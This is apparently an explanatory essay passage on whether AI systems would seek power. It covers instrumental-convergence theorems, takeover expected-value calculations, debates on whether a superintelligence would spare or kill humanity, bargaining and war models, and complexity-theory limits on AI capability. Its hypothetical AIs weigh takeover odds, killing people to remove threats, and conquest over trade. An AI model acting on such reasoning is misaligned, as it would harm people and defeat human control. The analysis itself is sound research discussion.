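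Finally, Sia prefers choices that allow more choices later. If she sees a different prize on each of five days and can take only one, the best prize comes after the first day four times in five, so she will usually wait. Turner and colleagues found a similar effect.

Gallow denies that these biases amount to a bias towards acquiring resources. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take. Anyone who assumes that a superintelligence could get rich with few drawbacks is already assuming something about its desires, because a drawback is something the agent doesn't want. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would delay the delivery.

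New technology and greater intelligence may also have unpredictable results, in which case Sia's preference for leaving less to chance would give her a reason to avoid them. Her preference for more choices can also lead her to risk death. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Since most of her possible plans involve playing at least once, she will probably play. Getting rid of people might also leave her with fewer choices, because other agents tend to create new decisions for her.

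### Where Gallow's model leaves resources out

One objection is that the decisions Gallow considers don't include actions like gathering resources, which put an agent in a better position to do other things later. We can't tell how often the best plan begins with such an action just from knowing that any two complete plans are equally likely to be preferred.

Suppose an agent has ten turns to move a dial, and can move it up or down one notch per turn. It can also spend its first turn fetching a tool that lets it move the dial ten notches on each later turn. The tool doesn't give it more choices on those turns or add any randomness. With the tool, the agent can move the dial 90 notches in either direction instead of 10, so it will fetch the tool whether it wants the dial as high as possible or as low as possible.

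Under Gallow's assumptions, however, the tool has no advantage. There are 1,024 plans without it and 512 with it, each equally likely to be best, so the best plan includes the tool one time in three. Choosing at random among the three possible first moves would give the same result. The results differ because Gallow assumes that Sia's desires for similar worlds are unrelated. If she likes the dial better at 10 than at 0, that is no reason to expect her to like it even better at 90.

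Under most goals that people can describe, similar outcomes have similar value. Someone who wants paperclips values a world with 1,001 of them about as much as a world with 1,000. Assuming that agents value outcomes this way is more realistic, and it brings back a reason to gather resources for agents that want as much of something as possible. But an agent that wanted the dial at exactly 6 would have no such reason and would leave the tool alone. Whether random goals favour gathering resources depends on how many of them are open-ended, and there is no standard list of possible goals or agreed way to weight them.

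### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probability distributions over outcomes. He makes weaker assumptions than Gallow about how an agent's desires arise. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than any other to be the agent's favourite, that no set of preferences is ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

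Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose one position over another if the first offers everything the second does and more. If the first would also let the agent do better whatever it wanted, the agent is virtually certain to choose it. Money, energy and computing power come close to giving an agent this advantage, but Tarsney calls the link with resources somewhat tenuous, because it is an idealisation to assume that they help with every possible goal. He also points out that most real choices involve giving something up, so one position will rarely offer everything that another does.

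When each option offers something the other lacks, there may be no general answer about which gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. With a veto, the agent rules out one outcome and the other three become equally likely. With a boost, it raises the chance of one outcome to a half and leaves each of the others with a sixth. An easy-to-please agent values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. A hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. Their expected values are:

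| Agent | Veto | Boost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to please | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The easy-to-please agent chooses the veto because it only needs to avoid one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent chooses the boost. Tarsney uses examples like this to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do.

The difficulty disappears if the agents can gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents would then get 1, the maximum, and nearly absolute power would be almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence better predicts the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining such power than that of agents with many rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and means giving up other things, such as a quiet life.

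Suppose that an agent values its prospects under human control at 0.6, a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0. It gains by attempting a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. A weak AI would therefore leave people in charge, but it might try to take over if it became much more capable. The prediction that an AI would seek power is strongest for highly capable systems, which critics who appeal to technical limits think nobody can build. Tarsney acknowledges that even a highly capable agent would not seize power if it had a strong enough aversion to doing so. But he thinks that someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than a liking for it.

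### What the mathematics settles

The theorems show that if agents are no more likely to want one outcome than another, more of them will keep their options open than give them up. This is one sense in which most possible goals favour power. No theorem shows that real agents' goals are spread this evenly across outcomes. Training could make power-seeking much rarer than a count of possible goals suggests if it is done well, or more common if it is done badly.

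Showing that an agent would gain power at people's expense also takes a further argument. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's power. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. People and a superintelligence might well be in that position, but that depends on what the superintelligence wants.

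Tarsney says that if the first superintelligent agent had only a 50 per cent chance of seeking power, that would be more than enough to worry about. Counting possible goals can't establish that figure or rule it out.

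## Would sparing humanity cost a superintelligence too much?

Suppose somebody builds a superintelligence that wants ever more resources. People might still survive if sparing them meant giving up very little and the superintelligence had even a weak reason to do so. But survival is much less than flourishing. For example, people could live in a sealed shelter for centuries with no say over their future.

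Sparing people could set a superintelligence back in three ways: they would use resources, working around them would cause delays, and they would pose a threat while they could still resist. Debates often merge these three, but an AI's strength and its rivals affect each one differently.

### The resources people use

The Sun shines equally in all directions. At Earth's distance *d*, its light passes through a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth blocks a disc of area π*r*², where *r* is its radius. With both lengths in metres, Earth's share of the sunlight is

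π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) would lose 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion.

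Bare survival needs much less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so by Yudkowsky's estimate 800 gigawatts would power everyone's body, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food would take more, but an AI could meet people's bodily needs and still take nearly everything else that sunlight supports, including forests and oceans.

The AI might also want the Sun. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that advanced computers need mass-energy. Leaving the Sun intact would be a huge sacrifice for an AI confined to the solar system, although it could take the Sun apart and light the Earth with lamps. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so an AI that could reach the rest of them would give up at most one star in 100 billion by sparing the Sun.

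### The delay

Greenblatt, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, thinks an AI that spared humanity would probably lose more from the delay than from the resources it gave up. Very rapid industrial growth could boil the oceans or destroy the living world, so an AI that wanted to keep people alive might have to build more slowly. He expects the delay to be less than a month, and thinks it would very probably be less than a year.

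Delay matters to an AI that seeks resources in other galaxies because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of its reach. If the resources it could reach shrank steadily to nothing over ten billion years, a year's delay would lose it one part in ten billion, and a month's delay about one part in 120 billion. Greenblatt estimates that keeping the Earth habitable would probably take less than a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach. Keeping people in shelters would take less. Scanning their brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth, but not everyone would regard that as survival. Greenblatt counts it as death if the person would object on reflection.

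Delay sets an AI back far more if it has rivals. Suppose two AIs of equal size have industries that double every week. If one pauses its growth for four weeks to protect people, the other becomes 16 times as large, and the first AI's share of their combined industry falls from half to about 6 per cent. In a reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano similarly argues that a few days' delay hardly matters to AIs as a whole but could decide which AI gets most of the resources. He thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

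### The threat people pose

Soares argues that an AI would have a reason to kill people even if it didn't need their resources. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a serious rival. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever or preparing for whatever they built next.

Christiano agrees that a fairly weak AI might find killing people the easiest way to win. But he thinks a very powerful one could devote much less than a trillionth of its resources to security and still keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion. People would therefore be a bigger threat to an AI during a takeover than after it.

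A slight concern for people might not restrain an AI during that dangerous period. If killing most of humanity would raise its chance of a successful takeover from 90 to 91 per cent, sparing them would mean giving up a hundredth of everything it hoped to gain, ten million times as much as a billionth. Levin, in a response to Greenblatt on LessWrong, expects people to fight back rather than just die as a side effect of industry. He therefore thinks a takeover would probably cause either relatively few deaths or extinction.

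### Why an AI might pay, or refuse

Yudkowsky responds to all these small numbers much as Benson-Tilsen and Soares respond to Tipler, by arguing that sparing people still means giving up some resources. Even if Arnault spent his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases, and there are far more things than that he could buy, so he would probably never buy any particular one. An AI with no interest in people would likewise have no reason to leave the particular gap in its Dyson sphere that lets sunlight reach Earth.

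This refutes the claim that people would be safe simply because the solar system is large. It doesn't show that an AI would have no interest in people, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim it does. He grants that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to.

Christiano replies that if sparing people takes between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources, even a tiny preference for their survival would be enough reason to do it. He estimates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would pay much more than that to preserve the environment, or to respect gods they doubt exist. An AI's preferences may form in a similarly messy way, and people would be prominent in its history because they created it. Christiano knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would make him confident that an AI wouldn't care at all. By the same reasoning, an AI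 that slightly disliked people could act on that dislike, because doing so would also take few of its resources.

Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85 per cent chance that AIs that had taken over would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and about a 70 per cent chance that they would have this motivation and that it would be enough. It might not be enough if the AIs were impatient or caught in an industrial race. They might also neglect to act on it, much as large organisations neglect tasks that would take little effort but have little to do with their main work.

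Overall, Greenblatt estimates a 25 per cent chance of human extinction if misaligned AIs take over, and expects about half of all people to die. He attributes most of the extinction risk to industrial expansion, and less to killings during the takeover and to AIs that want to kill people or alter them against their will. He calls the subject very speculative, and the numbers are guesses. They also cover only survival, and he expects survivors to have lost their power and the long-run future to be much worse than it could have been.

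### What a slight concern might aim at

A commenter on Greenblatt's post gives an example in which an AI spares people but offers them little else. The AI counts killing a living person as a loss of 1, and values a star at 1,000 if it uses the star itself and 10 if it gives it to people. Killing all eight billion people would be a loss of eight billion, so the AI would give up almost eight million stars to avoid that. But it would never give people a star they didn't need, because it would lose 990 by doing so. The commenter puts the chance of an AI caring about people in this way at only about 1 per cent, because developers would have to get a good deal right and still lose control.

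Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that a slight concern for people would lead to even this much. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they consider an AI with millions or billions of preferences, including one for "free people getting what they want". Even if the AI devoted a billionth of the universe to that preference, people might not have a good future, because the AI's other preferences could distort that one and the AI could interpret it in many ways.

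For example, the AI might count nearly all living things as people and so build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Or it might decide that human bodies take up too much matter, digitise everyone's brain and leave the digital people to themselves in a simulated world. The first of them to master that world could become permanent dictators.

Soares and Yudkowsky offer these as illustrations, not predictions. The examples are more convincing about flourishing than about survival, because an AI could misunderstand what makes a human life go well and still recognise that killing someone is different from leaving them alive. A commenter on Soares's post suggests that an AI shaped by human culture might respect other beings' boundaries. That motive would lead it to leave existing people alone, even if it didn't know what was best for them. But Soares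 thinks that making a superintelligence care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it reflects and becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

### Trade and conquest

An AI that didn't care about people might still trade with them. Economists have long known that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Making everything at home takes Freedonia 26 hours of work and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps them for some of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45 to get the same food.

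This calculation compares trading with working alone, but leaves out a third option, in which Freedonia takes Sylvania's land. After cars arrived, horses could still pull carts, but their work was no longer always worth the hay they ate, and some were slaughtered for glue. People would be safe only if what they produced with their sunlight was worth more to the AI than what it could make with the same light, which Yudkowsky thinks would be odd. Similarly, in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades only while it gains more from trade than from force.

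Force is less attractive to an AI that might lose, as in Tarsney's example of a takeover. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggests that people who can't make AIs reliably safe could use this by building AIs whose demands are easy to satisfy, and by making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI would get from cooperation and from conquest.

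Suppose that people offer an AI 1 per cent of all resources, that conquest would give it everything, and that a failed attack would leave it with nothing. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, it gains by attacking whenever its chance of winning is above 1 per cent. If the first 1 per cent instead gives it 95 per cent of the value it would get from having everything, it gains by attacking only when that chance is above 95 per cent, even though it still always prefers more resources to less.

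Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses a model from the study of human wars to explain why such bargains might fail. War destroys things, so there is usually some division of resources that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose people and AIs compete for 100 units, each side is equally likely to win, and each would lose 10 units by fighting. Each side can then expect 40 units from war, so both do better with an even split, which gives them 50. But if both sides think they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 60 units from war, and no division of 100 units can satisfy both. Goldstein considers such disagreement about the odds especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure.

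Rapid progress in AI would make bargaining even harder. People who expected an AI to be far stronger next year would have little reason to trust a division agreed today, and might prefer to fight while they could still win. Goldstein therefore proposes limiting how far AI capabilities can grow.

His model covers AIs with roughly human levels of power. He says it no longer applies when one side is dramatically stronger, because that side would lose almost nothing in a conflict, as when a person steps on an anthill. So trade can help protect people from the AIs that come before a superintelligence, but much less from a superintelligence itself. Even a successful bargain might not let people flourish, since the AI would only have to offer them something better than war.

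### Being judged by other powerful agents

A superintelligence with nothing to fear from people might still spare them because it could one day meet aliens who cared what had happened to its creators and would reward it for keeping them alive. Christiano also suggests that beings who wanted to survive could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had won a conflict, then reward those that behaved kindly. An AI that had apparently defeated humanity couldn't be certain that it wasn't in such a simulation.

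If sparing people takes few resources, even an unlikely reward for doing so is worth considering. Suppose it took a billionth of an AI's resources. A one-in-a-million chance of increasing those resources by 1 per cent would then bring an expected gain ten times as large as what the AI gave up. But the AI would have to reason this way, and whoever offered the reward would have to want humanity in particular to survive. The commenter on Greenblatt's post objects that even kind aliens might think a trillion happy beings elsewhere made up for the loss of humanity.

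Soares accepts that an AI might save scans of people's brains to sell to aliens, and he doesn't rule out a small human future in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid. He cares more about humanity losing the chance to make the rest of the universe wonderful.

### Would any changed descendants be as bad?

Hanson thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's case against AI would also apply to humanity's own descendants. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, he notes that culture and natural selection will keep changing what people want. If a mind's origins are such a poor guide to its later goals, nobody can predict what much more powerful descendants will want either. By the same reasoning, those descendants would kill anyone weaker than themselves. If joy is also very rare among possible minds, they wouldn't be happy, and people today should try to prevent almost any change.

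Hanson considers this absurd and rejects the premises. He thinks that joy may be common, that training reveals something about what a mind will want, and that people might have a long time to respond to AIs' behaviour and reward what they like.

A commenter on his review replies with a comparison to car engines. Most ways of putting iron together don't make a good engine, and random changes to an engine's blueprint will wreck it, but skilled engineers can still improve the design. On this view, descendants can change a great deal and still have good lives if beings who value joy deliberately bring up others who value it.

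In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares also call a future locked into 21st-century values dystopian, and hope that people will one day live alongside strange new civilisations. They object to giving absolute power to a mind that doesn't value such variety, because it could prevent any other civilisation from existing. They also doubt that a superintelligence would necessarily be conscious. If it weren't, there might be nobody left to enjoy the future it made.

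The engine comparison shows that someone can fear careless AI development without fearing all change. It is a weaker reply to Hanson's point about culture, because nobody designed most of the cultural change of the past thousand years, and people still enjoy jokes and love their children, perhaps because human bodies and brains changed little. AIs don't share that biology, although they do learn from human culture. Hanson's long period of rewarding good behaviour would also give people a chance to correct mistakes, but only if AIs stayed weak enough to need the rewards.

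## Do hard problems stop a system that can approximate?

How much an AI would lose by sparing people matters only if it can become strong enough to take what it wants. Critics such as Naam and Myhrvold doubt that it can, partly because many useful problems are hard in the technical sense. Gwern reconstructs their argument in steps. The first three are that most tasks that matter to an agent are hard in this sense, that agents can solve only small instances of them, and that the best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger instances than the others. The later steps, about rewards and long-term consequences, depend on these three.

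### Ways around a hard problem

Mathematicians call the delivery van's round trip the travelling salesman problem. With 85,900 stops, the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits, yet Gwern reports that solvers have found the shortest route for one trip of that size. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible.

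It is possible to tell how close a route is to the best one without knowing the best one, by calculating a length that no route can beat. Every round trip uses two roads at each city, one to arrive and one to leave. Adding up the lengths of those roads city by city counts each road twice, once at each end, so the trip's length is half the total. Doing the same sum with the two shortest roads at each city therefore gives a length that no route can beat. Solvers use more refined versions of this bound. If the bound is 10,000 kilometres and a route takes 10,004.74, perfect planning could save at most 4.74 kilometres. Finding out whether any saving is possible may take an enormous amount of computation, but a delivery company can skip it and use the route it has.

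Worst-case hardness is also a poor guide to the typical case. The satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard, is to find true-or-false values for a set of variables that meet every condition on a list. Many planning problems can be translated into this form. Gwern cites 2012 work by the computer scientist Jussi Rintanen, whose planner solved a satellite-scheduling benchmark with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million conditions. Trying every combination would have been hopeless, but the search took 14.5 seconds, and the planner never had to change a value it had chosen. However, the planner had all the relevant information about its small artificial world, which is rare in real planning.

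An opponent can sometimes force the worst case. Quicksort, a popular sorting method, is usually fast but slows down badly on certain lists, and an attacker can send those lists to overload a computer. People who opposed an AI might likewise try to give it the hardest problems they could find.

Another way around hardness is to use a method that suits the particular problem. Suppose an examiner has to sort a million exam scripts by mark. Any method that only compares two scripts at a time may need more than 18 million comparisons. But if the marks are whole numbers from 0 to 100, the examiner can put each script on one of 101 piles and finish after a million placements. This doesn't contradict the theorem about comparisons, which covers only methods that sort by comparing scripts.

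Some methods save time by accepting a small risk of error. If a randomised test passes a bad answer at most a quarter of the time, ten independent runs will all pass it less than once in a million. Gwern points out that after only a few repetitions, a hardware fault caused by cosmic rays is a more likely source of error than the test itself.

An agent can also change the problem. A self-driving car that sees less well than a human driver can use laser sensors to measure distances directly, so it doesn't have to solve the problem that the human visual system solves.

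These methods undermine the first two steps of the argument. Gwern objects to the third because complexity classes deliberately leave out constant factors, such as the speed of the hardware and the quality of the code. Two agents can face the same growth in work while one runs a thousand times faster. How much that speed helps depends on the growth rate. If work doubles with each added item, it helps very little, which supports the critics' argument. If each item adds 1 per cent to the work, the growth is still exponential, but a thousandfold advantage allows nearly 700 more items.

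Together, the objections show that knowing a problem belongs to a hard class isn't enough to predict how well an agent will do on the instances it meets. Some important problems may still have no easy way around them. People may also overestimate how often heuristics succeed, because nobody attempts the searches that look hopeless.

### How good a system would have to be

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, observes that robots wouldn't need to solve every NP problem quickly to defeat humanity. They would need to be smarter than people and to have imperfect heuristics that were better than the imperfect ones people got from evolution. Any limit that follows from P ≠ NP plausibly applies to brains as well as computers.

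A proposed limit therefore prevents catastrophe only if it lies below the ability needed to overpower people. Suppose a perfect strategist would score 100, people score 60, and people can fend off any opponent who scores below 75. A limit that kept AIs below 70 would protect people, but a limit of 90 would not, even though an AI at 90 would still be far from perfect. The real threshold depends on how strong and well defended people are, and the theorems of complexity theory contain no information about either.

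For the roboticist, the questions are whether heuristics good enough to reach 75 exist and whether anyone can find them. Aaronson's point removes one reason to think they can't exist, but it doesn't settle either question.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, makes a similar reply to Walsh. He agrees that undecidable problems will stay undecidable, but says a system can count as superintelligent without solving them, since there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. Physical limits on computation also exist, but may lie too far above human ability to matter. His further argument, that quantum computers or undiscovered kinds of computation would avoid most of the limits, is much weaker. Aaronson (2005), in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, surveyed proposals for solving NP-complete problems by physical means, from soap bubbles to quantum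 computing and time travel, and didn't believe any of them would work efficiently. Yampolskiy's reply doesn't depend on such machines, because a system that can't solve the worst cases may still count as superintelligent.

### Where hardness holds

Cryptography is the clearest case of a limit that more intelligence may not overcome. A common kind of encryption uses a 128-bit key, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Good approximations don't help, and designers choose the system so that typical instances are hard, which is not true of planning delivery rounds. But the security of most encryption rests on unproven assumptions, and a large quantum computer could break some widely used systems. The one-time pad is an exception. It uses a random key that is as long as the message and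 never reused. Without the key, no amount of computing can recover the message, because every message of that length is equally consistent with the encrypted text.

Adams wants to build this kind of barrier around AI in his Pebblebed essay, but it protects only what the mathematics covers. Spies also steal keys and get malware into isolated networks on USB drives, and Gwern concludes that the exact difficulty of the underlying problem is often among the least important influences on a system's security. A superintelligence that couldn't break a cipher might still get the message from someone with access who was willing to share it.

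Some problems are hard even to approximate. Fortnow's survey of research on P and NP is the source for the history of these limits, which were discovered through work on interactive proofs, in which one party tries to convince another that a claim is true. The best-known limit concerns a version of satisfiability in which every condition offers three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". If someone sets each variable by tossing a coin, a condition fails only when all three alternatives fail, which has a ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛ chance of happening. Coin tosses therefore meet ⅞ of the conditions on average, or 7,000 out of 8,000.

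Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to meet a noticeably larger share of the conditions than coin flips would. No such method can guarantee 88 per cent on every instance, even when all the conditions can be met at once.

Walsh was therefore right that heuristics have limits too. The travelling salesman problem is a fairly favourable example when the points lie on a flat map, because efficient methods can get within any chosen percentage of the shortest route. If the distances are replaced by arbitrary numbers, such as ticket prices, no efficient method can guarantee a total within even a thousand times the lowest, unless P = NP. But Håstad's theorem is also about the worst case, and solvers meet every condition on many large practical instances, as Rintanen's planner did.

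Planning with incomplete information is the hard problem most directly relevant to conflict. For example, a robot might have to choose between two actions 20 times and get one of two sensor readings after each action. Its plan must specify what to do after every possible sequence of readings, which makes 1,048,575 decision points. With two options at each, the number of possible plans has more than 315,000 digits. Finding the best plan is PSPACE-hard in general, even when the number of steps is limited. If the number of steps is unlimited, no program can always decide whether a plan exists that will succeed with a given probability.

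A superintelligence planning against people would not know what they knew or intended, so it could not expect to find a perfect plan. But the people wouldn't have full knowledge of the AI either. Poker players also lack full information, and programs have beaten leading professionals since 2017 without calculating perfect play. Incomplete information makes a takeover riskier for the AI, and Tarsney's example suggests that enough risk could deter it, but we can't infer from this which side would plan better.

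### The theorem about learning to be human

Other complexity arguments concern how an AI could acquire its abilities. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that nobody can feasibly build a system with human-like cognition by training it on data. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can use any learning method, present or future. She has perfect data that pairs situations with things people might do in them, and she wants a program that behaves roughly as people do.

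Dr Ingenia has to meet a very low standard. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show any of ten of them in a given situation, a program that picks at random will look human 1 per cent of the time. Her program only has to beat this by a "non-negligible" margin, meaning one that shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*, the number of bits needed to describe the situation. Her method only has to produce such a program with non-negligible probability.

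The proof links her task to an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples, each a string of bits labeled 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a small, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin flip. The problem is to determine which is true. Shuichi Hirahara had shown in 2022 that this is intractable.

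Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and run the method on them.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this enough times to make bad luck unlikely, and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

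Every stage would be efficient, so Perfect-vs-Chance would be tractable. Since it isn't, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no efficient method can do what Dr Ingenia wants. They infer that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys", which look human until someone tests them rigorously. They also reject building a mind piece by piece, because an efficient way of making and joining the pieces would again solve the intractable problem efficiently.

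In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out a gap between the theorem and this conclusion. Dr Ingenia starts with data about human behaviour, but the proof requires her method to work on data from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including sources constructed to be unlearnable. A method that learned from people could still fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance. The theorem therefore shows that no efficient method can learn everything that an efficient program can do, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s.

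Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with other tasks. The same reasoning would imply that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, though neural networks do so. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is trivially easy.

Real data have structure that learning methods can exploit. Convolutional neural networks look for the same small patterns all over an image, which works for photographs but would be useless for random dots. Guerzhoy calls such built-in tendencies inductive biases. A successful proof would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and then show that no method has a bias that suits it. One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so data about people must contain unlearnable parts. But people have little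 working memory and use pen and paper for long calculations. The steps may be easy to learn if the data include what they wrote down. Without those notes, the task may be impossible simply because information is missing, as it would be to predict messages encrypted with a secret one-time pad.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is feasible, and human behaviour could be hard to learn even if his objection is correct. Even a repaired theorem would have to pass Aaronson's test. A system could overpower people without behaving like them if it could predict and influence them well enough for its purposes.

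Guerzhoy (2026) argues from evolution in a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced organisms that use language. If producing them were intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He grants that the second is possible, because only a planet where it happened would have anyone to discuss it. The argument is suggestive, but intractability describes how the work grows as instances of a problem get larger, and evolution had to succeed only once, with a whole planet and billions of years to do it. Its success shows that human-level minds are physically possible, which van Rooij and colleagues don't deny, but not that engineers have the resources to make one.

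### What a transformer can work out

Some critics argue that the design of today's language models limits what they can compute. Most of these models are transformers, neural networks that split text into small pieces called tokens and pass it through a fixed number of layers. To read *n* tokens, a standard transformer compares each with the others, so the work grows roughly as *n*², regardless of how hard the question is. If a question needs 2ⁿ steps, a model that has to answer immediately can't reliably calculate the answer.

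A single pass probably can't handle some easier tasks either. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the model has to say where it ends up after a list of swaps, such as "first and third" or "second and fifth". The effect of each swap depends on the result of the last, and the number of layers doesn't increase as the list gets longer. Theorists expect that no transformer of fixed depth can do this in one pass for lists of every length, although their proof depends on an unproven assumption about complexity classes.

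A person would solve the puzzle by noting the ball's position after each swap, and a language model can do that too. It reads its own notes as it goes, and each one is easy to work out from the one before. The number of layers then limits only what the model can do between notes. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that an idealised transformer that may write a polynomial number of intermediate steps can solve every problem in P. A model that can write and run programs can also pass the delivery round to a specialised solver, so the transformer's own speed at route-finding doesn't matter.

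Notes and tools don't make NP-hard problems easy in the worst case. Long calculations also create more chances for error. If each step is right 99.9 per cent of the time and one mistake ruins the result, a calculation of 1,000 steps succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.99 per cent, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Checking intermediate results can improve these odds, though some results are hard to check. The bounds on transformers are therefore a good reason not to trust an instant answer to a long problem, but a poor reason to expect a limit on what a system built around a transformer can do.

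Many sceptics don't rely on such theorems. Guerzhoy examined prominent arguments against language models and found that surprisingly many are doubts about what the models will learn, even when they seem to be about what the models could represent. For example, critics often compare language models to n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. An n-gram model can't add two numbers of arbitrary length, because the digits it needs may lie too far back. A large neural network can represent far more, but whether it will learn the right procedure from its data has to be tested.

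### Protein folding and mathematics

Protein folding is one such test. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. In simplified models, finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard, and Naam classed some important cases of folding as exponentially difficult. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them.

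AlphaFold 2 learned from known structures and the patterns that evolution leaves in related proteins, without solving an NP-hard problem in general. Natural proteins are also unlikely to be worst cases, because a protein that took billions of years to find its shape would be useless to an organism. This fits the doubts in Aaronson's survey about whether physical processes such as protein folding can solve NP-complete problems. If nature doesn't solve the hardest instances, a program can predict what nature does without solving them either. Naam was right that exact simulation of large molecules is intractable, and it remains so, but many protein shapes can be predicted without it.

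Mathematics is a more direct test of Myhrvold's suggestion that hard problems would keep people in work. A computer can quickly check a proof written in a formal language, but the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Even so, AI working within a fixed budget solved 2 of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that people hadn't solved. That is a low rate, but a larger budget or a better system might raise it. AI also disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for decades.

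None of this casts doubt on P ≠ NP. Aaronson, in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, says it is a very common misunderstanding that P ≠ NP would stop computers from replacing human mathematicians. P ≠ NP suggests only that machines that overtake people will, like people, have no general-purpose way to automate mathematical discovery.

Both successes came in fields with unusually good feedback. A researcher can compare a predicted protein structure with a measured one, and a computer can check a formal proof, so an AI can practise on many examples and learn which attempts worked. An AI planning to overpower humanity could rehearse parts of the plan, such as breaking into computers, but it couldn't practise the whole plan and start again after a failure.

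## Do the returns to intelligence level off near the human range?

A superintelligence might gain little from handling hard problems better than people do. If people already do the tasks that decide who has power nearly as well as possible, it would be only slightly better at them. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom" and gives two reasons why a task might have little of it. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly.

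### How far ahead anyone can see

Predicting a chaotic system is hard in this way. If errors double every *d* days, a forecast stays useful for

*T* = *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*)

days, where *e* is the error at the start and *E* is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. This is why measurements a thousand times as precise added only about 20 days to the weather forecast described earlier.

Pinball is even harder to predict. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the disks on the table. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk. By the same arithmetic, a player who knew the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre could follow it for about three bounces. Measuring a million times more precisely would add fewer than nine bounces.

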